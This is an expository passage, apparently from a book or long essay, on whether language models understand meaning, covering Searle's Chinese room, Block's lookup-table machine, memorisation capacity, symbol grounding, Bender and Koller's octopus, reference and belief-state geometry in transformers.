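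The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland suspected that Searle was assuming what he had to prove. They pointed out that someone who waved a magnet in a dark room and saw no light might wrongly conclude that light can't be electromagnetic. Shuffling symbols in a room may be an equally poor way to find out whether symbols can produce meaning. Searle replied that electromagnetism has physical effects to investigate, whereas 0s and 1s have none except to bring about the program's next step. A running computer does have physical effects, but he set these aside because strong AI treats the hardware as irrelevant. His reply is fair against strong AI, but it does little to refute the claim that a particular computer understands because of how its physical states affect one another and the world.

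### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He attacks the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition improves on Turing's test because it doesn't depend on how gullible the judge is or which questions the judge asks.

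Block imagined a team of programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the questioner types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It will respond sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent according to the definition. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of all its replies, including any good puns.

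Block used a chess example to answer the objection that he had changed the meaning of "intelligence", which people ordinarily judge by what someone says and does. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Once people learn this, they stop taking the games as evidence of Jones's skill, and they don't need a new definition of skill to do so. Block excluded only certain ways of producing answers, and he didn't require an intelligent being to work like a human. If friendly Martians turned out to process information very differently from us, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

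The obvious difficulty with the machine is its size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings 100 tokens long is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A hundred tokens is about 75 English words, enough for a short exchange. Most strings of that length are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁷⁰ would remain, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block considered an hour's conversation. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour allows for 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He noted that the machine could save space by storing only one reply to each remark. The questioner's 50 sentences would still produce about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

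Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence covers every conceivable system, so one conceivable exception refutes it. His case shows that giving sensible answers is not the same as understanding, and that whether a system understands depends partly on how it produces its answers. It doesn't show that any real system works like his machine, or even that this is likely, and Block thought it obvious that people don't work that way.

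*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the lookup-table machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. Unlike a person, a machine built for an hour's conversation will have nothing to say after that. Block's answer was that the programmers could prepare for a test of any given length, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

Daniel Dennett suggested keeping the definition but adding that the resources the system needs must not grow exponentially. Block replied that this supported his view, since the added condition concerns what happens inside the system. The condition also helps in judging real systems. If a system far too small to hold the table still answers a wide range of new questions sensibly, it must be producing many of its answers in some other way.

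### How much a trained network stores

The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, or about 6 × 10¹² bits, so the model can't contain Block's table. A sceptic can still hold a weaker view, described by Beckmann and Queloz, that language models approximate Block's machine. On this view, the models are more flexible than a fixed table but still depend on shallow patterns in their training text. How plausible this is depends partly on how much of that text the models store.

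Getting a model to produce a passage from its training data doesn't prove that it memorised the passage. A model that answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with the correct 31 digits may have seen them before or may have calculated them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore compared the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of such text, usually a larger one trained on much more of it. In simplified form, their measure is:

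bits memorised = log₂(the larger of p(model) and p(reference)) − log₂ p(reference)

Here p is the probability a model assigns to the passage. If the reference model assigns it 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the model under test assigns it 2⁻⁶⁰, the model under test has memorised 40 bits specific to that passage.

To find the limit, they trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

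This figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also found that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but at only about 0.8 bits per weight for networks memorising random labels. Both figures are the most that training achieved in the experiments, not proven maximums. Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models with at most 20 million weights. If their rate held for the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 379 billion weights, that model could memorise about 1.4 trillion bits. That is less than a tenth of a bit for each of its 15.1 trillion training tokens, whereas picking out one token from its vocabulary with no other information takes about 18 bits. Even if every bit of its weights stored training text, there would be only 0.4 bits per token.

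With real text, Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they produced the rest exactly. When the training set was very small, the models completed every training passage. As it grew, their success rate fell until it nearly matched their rate on passages they had never seen. At that point, they completed training passages because the text was predictable, not because they had stored it. The researchers had carefully removed duplicates, but ordinary training data may contain many copies of a popular poem or software licence. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models do memorise some sequences word for word.

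They also cite work from 2025 showing that models produce text found nowhere in their training data. Novelty alone proves little, since Shannon's random word sequences were also new. It matters more when the new text is a sensible answer to a new question, because a system that could only retrieve stored answers would have none to retrieve. Such answers, together with the limits on storage, are reason to reject the suggestion that a trained network is literally one of Block's machines.

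A limit on storage doesn't rule out a weaker version of the machine that Block also described. People in conversation misread sentences, get bored and wander off the point, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks from the chatbot ELIZA. ELIZA ranked keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" would trigger a reply about fathers, such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" These tricks take little space, so a limit on storage can't distinguish them from a calculation that reflects how the subject works. One model may use both, and finding out which produced a given answer requires looking inside the model.

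### Rules that nobody wrote

The man in Searle's room follows rules that a person wrote, whereas a trained network follows a procedure that gradient descent produced by adjusting the network's weights. The engineers who ran the training may not know any Chinese, even if the network answers in Chinese.

This difference matters only indirectly to Block's argument. He said that if people built a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. But he also said that his table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing would be just as simple. Learning doesn't guarantee anything better than a lookup table. The networks that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings also learned through gradient descent,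 but they learned only a list of those strings.

Searle held that any meaning in a computer's symbols exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. For a trained network, he would presumably have to add the people who wrote the training text, since the programmers never supplied the answers. Training doesn't affect his premise that programs are formal, because that premise doesn't depend on where a program came from. After training, the weights are a fixed list of numbers, which Searle could take into the room along with the tokenizer's vocabulary. He would turn the characters into numbers, multiply and add as instructed, draw a random number to select a character, and pass that character out. For a model with 8 billion weights, each token would take him roughly 16 billion steps of arithmetic, or about five hundred years at one step a second. He would not learn Chinese by doing this,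 even if he also did the training by hand, adjusting the weights a little after each batch of text.

Searle had already extended the argument to neural networks in the 1990 article. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one part of the network. One man could compute alone anything they compute together, given enough time, so Searle saw no reason why running the steps in parallel should produce understanding. The systems reply applies to the gym as it did to the room, because the fact that none of the people understands Chinese doesn't settle whether the whole gym does.

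The evidence about storage doesn't affect Searle's argument. A rule book that listed every reply and one that calculated new replies would both be formal, and according to premise 3 no formal procedure is enough for meaning. Block disagreed with Searle. He thought that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that others aren't because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. So one can consistently accept Block's argument and reject Searle's, and one can think that Block's argument doesn't apply to a trained network without taking this to refute Searle's.

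Premise 3 has not been refuted, but the room doesn't prove it, and the argument from chess and the stock market shows only that shapes alone don't determine meaning. A language model's tokens also have a history that the symbols in Searle's story lack. Most of them come, directly or through other models' output, from people who were writing about hamburgers, elections and many other things. The symbol grounding problem and a thought experiment about an eavesdropping octopus both concern whether a system can recover any meaning from that history without contact with the things people wrote about.

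## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, described someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no language at all, because every definition would lead only to more symbols. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything except other symbols.

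Harnad proposed connecting some of the words to the senses. A child who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one. Only a basic set of words needs a direct connection to the world, and the rest can be connected through definitions. He was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks could help solve the problem by learning to recognise horses from sensory input. But a network that receives only text seems to be in the same position as the learner with no first language.

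### The argument from form

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this worry into an argument about language models. It has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. M is then a collection of pairs (e, i), and understanding e means recovering i.
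2. Communicative intents concern something outside language. "Open the window" is about a window.
3. A language model's training data contain only form, the visible or audible side of language. The model gets the e's without the i's.
4. The e's alone don't carry enough information to work out the pairs.

It follows that a model trained this way can't learn meaning. Bender and Koller draw the same conclusion about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across uses. The first premise is a working definition, and the third was true of the models they had in mind, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth, which they support with thought experiments.

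In the best known of these, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

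O handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but may have noticed that they occur in the same contexts as "nail" and "mango". B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about such things, so O sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to offer, and the bear kills A before she can discover the deception.

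Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist starts to give advice. One continuation included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another included the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". They also had the model complete "Three plus five equals". Its answers were seven, six, ten and five, and one completion had no number. They argued that no pure language model could solve such problems.

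Bender and Koller give another example, about the programming language Java. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program's inputs and outputs, and then has to execute a program. They admit that this test is ridiculous and say that this is the point, because someone who knows what Java code means can execute it, and the training data contain nothing about execution.

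### Would anyone find the octopus out?

The octopus story contains a claim in principle, that O hasn't learned what the words mean, and a prediction, that a sensitive enough test will show this. Someone could accept the claim and reject the prediction. Searle, for example, argues that his room doesn't understand Chinese even though he stipulates that its answers are perfect.

The prediction has held up poorly. A current assistant will tell A not to run, to back away slowly, and to keep the longest stick between herself and the bear. It can also suggest improvements to a catapult from a description. Given a program that starts with x = 1 and replaces x with 2x + i for i = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, current models can work through the steps without running it, getting 2, 5, 12 and 27 before reaching the right answer, 58.

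Unlike the octopus, many of these models now learn from images as well as text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* uses "LLM" for systems that also process pictures and tool commands. Post-training adds people's judgements of answers and the results of running programs. GPT-3, released in the same year as the octopus thought experiment, is a better test of Bender and Koller's prediction because it had learned only to predict text. It could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few worked examples, so they were wrong about arithmetic, although they could still say that GPT-3 was relating one set of marks to another.

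O may also have failed simply because the two islanders' chat never mentioned bears, whereas the web is full of survival manuals and accounts of attacks. A person who had only read about bears could give decent advice to A. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people constantly find new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That would be true if O could only memorise, like Block's machine, but trained networks don't answer only from memory.

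Bender and Koller also accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from the unit tests in code on GitHub. These are short programs that check other programs, for example by stating that `add(3, 5)` should return 8, so the text includes both inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller add that developers would have to equip the system to recognise and interpret the tests, but this seems unnecessary. A model that predicts text lowers its loss by giving "8" a high probability where it appears in the test, and one way to do so is to work out what the function returns, which the model can do without being told that the line is a test.

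Ordinary writing contains similar records. A recipe may be followed by complaints about how the cake turned out, and a request may be followed by a report of what someone did about it. The complaints and reports are only words, but they are evidence of what other words were for. The argument needs its fourth premise to hold for text like this as well as for telegraph chat, and the octopus story doesn't show that it does.

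They also allow that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from text combined with photographs, or from texts labelled with how they are related. The assistants that people use have had training of this kind, so the argument as it stands doesn't apply to them, though it still applies to a text-only base model.

### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave the sceptical view its best-known name. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Bender maintained this position in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. Readers supply the meaning, in their account, as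 A did for O's messages.

Calling language models parrots makes one claim about how they produce text and another about whether they grasp its meaning. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, agrees that models don't understand meaning but rejects the claim that they only parrot. Durt uses "co-text" for the words surrounding a word, and "context" for everything that affects its meaning, including the situation and people's behaviour. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on the context. In Durt's view, models don't understand meaning because they process only co-text. They do more than parrot because people's use of language in real situations has shaped the patterns in the co-text, and a model that captures those patterns can make up for much of the missing context.

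### Words with a history

Luke is taking a logic class and has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly says that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved it. If Luke texts this sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

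In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a model's words are more like Luke's or the ants'. They draw on externalism, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's view that what a word refers to depends on more than what is in the speaker's head. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because a chain of earlier speakers and writers leads back to him. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have said the same things about "water", but one community would have been talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

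Form alone doesn't settle what words refer to, as Bender and Koller say. But the text a model trains on also has a history that connects it with the things its words name, such as water and Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to it.

The main objection is that a model perhaps can't intend anything. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from, a condition that Cappelen and Dever discuss in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children use names successfully without thinking about reference, so an implicit intention to use a name as other speakers do should be enough. They leave open whether models have such an intention.

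Others try to do without the intention. Millière and Buckner report Koch's suggestion that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use, and Pepp's view that mechanical repetition can pass on reference without any intention. If Pepp is right, reference requires very little of the speaker, so the reply can establish less. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model's words could likewise be about coconuts even if the model had no idea what A wanted to know about them. Inherited reference answers the charge that a model's words are about nothing, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller's question, which was whether the model could learn what people mean.

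### Meaning as a place among other meanings

Some terms have meaning without referring to any object. Nobody can point to justice, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use such cases to argue that reference doesn't determine meaning. Even "postage stamp", which does refer to objects, gets its meaning mainly from its connections with payment, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role. A stamp is roughly something paid for and attached to a letter to have it delivered, so it could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or be a pheromone used by intelligent ants.

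On this theory, text is good evidence about meaning because the people who wrote it were using the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning meaning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. They cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, and another in which large models could match this kind of structure to the real one after a few examples.

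A table of the distances between cities on a flat plain fixes their layout, but not which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Locating three cities that aren't in a line determines the positions of all the others. The octopus is like someone who has the table but not the locations of those three cities. In Piantadosi and Hill's view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but has other parts.

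The theory's main difficulty is that a network of relations between words may fit more than one set of things, just as the table fits every plain with cities at those distances until someone locates a city. The word "water", for example, has the same relations to other words on Earth and Twin Earth but refers to different substances. Millière and Buckner point out that Block's version of the theory included a concept's links with perception and behaviour, which a text-only model doesn't straightforwardly have. They add that if a meaning depends on the whole network, a change anywhere could change every meaning in it.

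Durt raises a related objection to an example from the linguist Christopher Manning. Someone who hears that a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe has learned part of what "shehnai" means, and Manning thinks models also learn meanings from such connections. Durt answers that the explanation helps only people who already understand "Indian" and "oboe". This is Harnad's distinction between learning a second language and learning a first.

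Piantadosi and Hill can accept some of this, because they treat reference as one part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not others. Their claim that models capture part of meaning is well supported. Their claim that models probably share the foundation of human meaning is much less certain, because that foundation may be what babies learn by seeing and handling things before they can talk.

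### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology like a library, which contains meaningful sentences but doesn't understand them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and begin by defending it. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is accidentally copied, the copy is still about Shakespeare, but its meaning is derivative because it comes from the biographer's original.

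Unlike photocopiers, models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another at random. The result might be "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because its words come from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. If a program instead picked every word at random and happened to produce a sensible sentence, they would not count it as meaningful. Language models reliably produce intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning without the model understanding anything.

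It is harder to explain how a name can refer to someone when the model invented it. When asked to pick a historical figure, invent a name for them and give true facts about them, GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the name couldn't have inherited its reference from the training data.

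Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each attempt to explain the name's reference by the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers, built it, wrote the prompt or read the reply. For instance, they think the name would still have referred to Robespierre if a random generator had produced the same prompt by chance. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so anyone who gives this theory some credence should take the case as some evidence that models have intentions.

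The description fits Robespierre, but it fits Louis de Saint-Just about as well, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in particular, something in the model's processing must make it so. One could test this by running the model many times from the end of the description and asking where Starlight was born. If it always answered Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, that would support the claim that the name refers to him. If it sometimes answered Decize, where Saint-Just was born, the name probably had no settled reference until it answered. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that one could also deny that such names refer, but that would mean treating apparently meaningful text as meaningless.

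### What training selects for

"Grounding" can mean a link to things in the world, to perception and movement, to other words, to other speakers' understanding, or to a body of knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish these meanings in *The Vector Grounding Problem* and argue that only links to the world would solve the modern version of Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees on that point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

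Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. Text can supply the information, because what people write depends on what the world is like. A base model has more trouble meeting the second condition, since next-token prediction selects states for predicting words. Many people mistakenly write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a good predictor has to reproduce the mistake where they would make it. But human raters should prefer the answer "Canberra". If post-training strengthens an internal state because it leads to correct answers, that state acquires the function of tracking which city is the capital, and it can then be wrong about this.

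Lederman and Mahowald object that base models also produce text that seems meaningful. It would be strange if a sentence about Canberra came to be about Canberra only after human feedback. This objection is stronger against post-training as an explanation of what a model's words mean than as an explanation of what its internal states mean, because a sentence can inherit its meaning from other writers even if the states that produced it have a different function. A more serious problem is that raters reward what they believe. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same training would select for "Sydney", so training may give the states the function of matching raters' opinions. Automatic checks avoid this problem for code, but programs can't check most statements about the world.

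Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that a model's grounded states can be about the world without anyone having to interpret them. They don't claim that a model with such states understands language.

### Images and bodies

These accounts differ on whether a camera or a robot body would change the answer. It would matter most on Harnad's account, in which words get their meaning through the senses. Bender and Koller think added data help to the extent that they reveal what speakers mean. They imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of unlabelled photographs. It still couldn't say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because nothing in its training connected the words with the pictures. Piantadosi and Hill expect that senses and the ability to act would enrich meanings a model already has, much as the discovery that water is H₂O enriched a word that already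 had meaning.

If a language model's words inherit their reference, the model needs neither a camera nor a body to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and they think his words refer to the outside world. The example is persuasive partly because Izzy is human, and readers assume that he wants to get out. Images make no difference to derivative meaning, since a photocopier can reproduce meaningful text without eyes. They would, however, create more cases that are hard to explain under bibliotechnism, because a model shown a photograph of a wall could invent a name for a crack that nobody had ever mentioned.

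Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. Training a model to match photographs with captions selects internal states that help with that task, which is no closer to tracking dogs than predicting text is. In their blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they note that models have since begun to handle more kinds of input and use tools more often. On their theory, these changes matter only if training rewards a model for representing the world correctly.

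Research suggests that pictures may not be enough for children to learn a language either. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German, and an experiment in which babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a live speaker but not from television. They conclude that children need interaction with other people, and that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone. But speech sounds are form, and software can learn to tell Mandarin sounds apart from recordings. The babies' failure therefore reflects how babies learn, and is poor evidence about what a machine could learn from the same material.

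## Why predicting text well might require a model of the world

A network trained to predict text might learn only which words tend to follow which, even if the text contains good evidence about the world. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a March 2023 conversation with NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, that good prediction requires more than that. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the culprit, and the task is to predict the name. Following the clues helps with this far more than knowing word frequencies. Sutskever concluded that a network that gets better at predicting such words understands the text better.

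He described text as "a projection of the world". That month he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. His argument can be set out in three premises:

1. What people write depends on the world, including what the writers know, want and feel.
2. Only a predictor that takes account of whatever the text depends on can reach the lowest possible loss.
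3. Training brings a network close to the lowest possible loss.

It follows that training gives a network a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some domain and that the network needs in order to succeed. The domain does not have to be the physical world. When the last word of a detective novel names the murderer, for example, that word depends on the author's plan for the plot, because no real murder took place.

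### Prediction as compression

Sutskever thought that anyone who compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains why a predictor is also a compressor. If the logarithm in the loss has base 2, the penalty for a token is the number of bits needed to record it for someone who has the same predictor. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10.

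A method called arithmetic coding achieves this. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual next token, then repeats the process within that part for each token that follows. More probable text leaves a wider interval, so fewer binary digits are needed to specify a point inside it. The receiver recovers the text by running the same predictor and retracing the divisions. The code for a whole text is at most about two bits longer than −log₂ P(text), so lowering the loss on a text amounts to shortening its compressed file.

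Delétang and colleagues compared language models with ordinary compression programs. Gzip, which looks for repeated strings, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size, and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 reduced it to 8.9%. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4% and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

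These results show that language models find patterns far outside their usual material, but FLAC also compresses speech, and nobody thinks it understands what is said. Neighbouring pixels and successive sound samples resemble each other, and a program can use that similarity without modelling what the picture or recording is about. Sutskever's argument must therefore be about the further compression a predictor can achieve after it has exploited these simple regularities.

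A fair comparison also has to include the size of the decompressor. Llama 2's weights, which are needed to decompress the text, take up about 14 gigabytes, so including them makes the compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia about 14 times as large as the original. The weights matter much less when a large model compresses its own training data, which take up far more space than the weights do.

### A source with a hidden position

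Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a simple source to show what the remaining savings can require. It emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its output might begin 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. What a predictor pays depends on what it keeps track of:

| What the predictor uses | Average loss, in bits per symbol |
|---|---|
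| Overall frequencies | 1 |
| The last symbol | 0.918 |
| The last two symbols | 0.667 |
| The position in the cycle | 0.333 |

Half the symbols are 0s and half are 1s, so predicting from frequencies alone is no better than tossing a coin. Knowing the previous symbol helps a little. Two out of three 0s are the fixed 0, and the next symbol is always 1. The rest are random bits, and the next symbol is always 0. A predictor should give 1 a probability of 2/3 after a 0, and similar reasoning gives 0 a probability of 2/3 after a 1. The average loss is −(2/3 log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 log₂ 1/3), or 0.918 bits per symbol. A predictor that knows the position has a loss of 0 bits on each of the two fixed symbols and 1 bit on the random one, an average of 1/3 bit per symbol.

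The output never states the position, so the predictor has to infer it. Its belief state is the probability it gives to each hidden state of the source, which it updates after each symbol x by Bayes' rule:

new belief in state j ∝ the sum over all states i of (old belief in i) × P(emit x and move to j | i)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the new beliefs are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose all three positions are equally likely at first and the predictor sees a 1. The chance of emitting a 1 was 1 at one position, 1/2 at another and 0 at the third. The predictor therefore gives a probability of 2/3 that it saw the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it saw a random bit. If a 0 comes next, it is equally likely to be the random bit that follows a fixed 1 or the fixed 0 that follows a random bit, so the predictor gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next.

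A predictor that had seen 0 and then 1 would also give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, but for a different reason. Only the two fixed symbols can produce 01, so a random bit must follow. The difference between 10 and 01 doesn't affect the next prediction, but it matters one step later. After 01 and any third symbol, the next symbol is certain to be 0, while after 100 it is certain to be 1. A predictor that discarded the difference would make worse predictions at that later step, so training on the next token alone can reward keeping information about the more distant future.

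This source is too simple to show that a predictor needs anything like a world model. Any three symbols in a row reveal the position, so a table with six rows reaches the lowest possible loss. A better test would use a source for which no table of recent symbols is enough.

### Belief states inside trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on such a source, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. A belief about which state the source is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs of an ideal observer form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever finer scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's internal states, which are lists of 64 numbers, to these beliefs, and the map's output showed the same fractal.

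A flexible enough fit can find a pattern in almost anything, so the researchers ran controls. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the picture collapsed to a point in the centre. The fractal also took shape gradually during training, as the loss fell.

Another source produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The network kept information about tokens further ahead. If it had kept only what it needed for the next token, its internal states for beliefs that give the same prediction should have been alike. But the distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between internal states, and the distances between next-token predictions accounted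 for only 31%. The information about later tokens was spread over several layers, and the last layer did not contain all of it.

These sources had at most five hidden states, and the experiments showed that the information was present but didn't test how the network updates it. Beckmann and Queloz add that an internal variable that correlates with something represents it only if the variable also plays a causal role in what the network does. And good prediction doesn't require a linear layout, since a hand-built transformer without one perfectly predicts the source with the matching bits.

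Later work found the same geometry in other networks and began to look for it in ordinary language. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that it also appears in recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 10. The transformers used about 10, although nothing in the tokens marked the five processes. When the processes weren't really independent, the transformers still began by separating them, even though this made their predictions somewhat less accurate.

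Jerpelea (2026, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*) had a language model write ordinary prose while a program nudged its internal state in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. Every twenty tokens or so, the program switched to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a much smaller model on the text alone and could read the active direction from its internal states 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writer. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction changed at random, reached 52% on the same passages. Most of the small model's success therefore came from recognising the mark each direction left on the prose, and only a little from learning the order in which the directions changed.

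Belief states are harder to identify in commercial models because nobody plants variables in the text they learn from. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the whole geometry predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also had support from experiments that altered the model's internal state, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The evidence for belief states is strong in small artificial cases but still thin for language. Games fall somewhere between those cases and language, and researchers have found the state of the board inside a network trained on Othello moves.

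### Grammar as a test case

Grammar is also a hidden structure behind text, and linguists were arguing about whether statistics can capture it long before large language models existed. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. Chomsky argued that any statistical model would treat the two as equally "remote" from English, since presumably neither had ever occurred in it.

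Chomsky also argued that no machine with a fixed, finite number of states could generate all and only the grammatical sentences of English. For example, in an ungrammatical string that starts with "the man who" and ends with "are here", any number of words can separate the two phrases. A model that looks back over a fixed number of words will miss the error if the gap is long enough. This is a sound objection to frequency tables like Shannon's. In a footnote, Chomsky did not rule out a more elaborate relation between statistics and syntax, but he knew of no proposal without obvious flaws.

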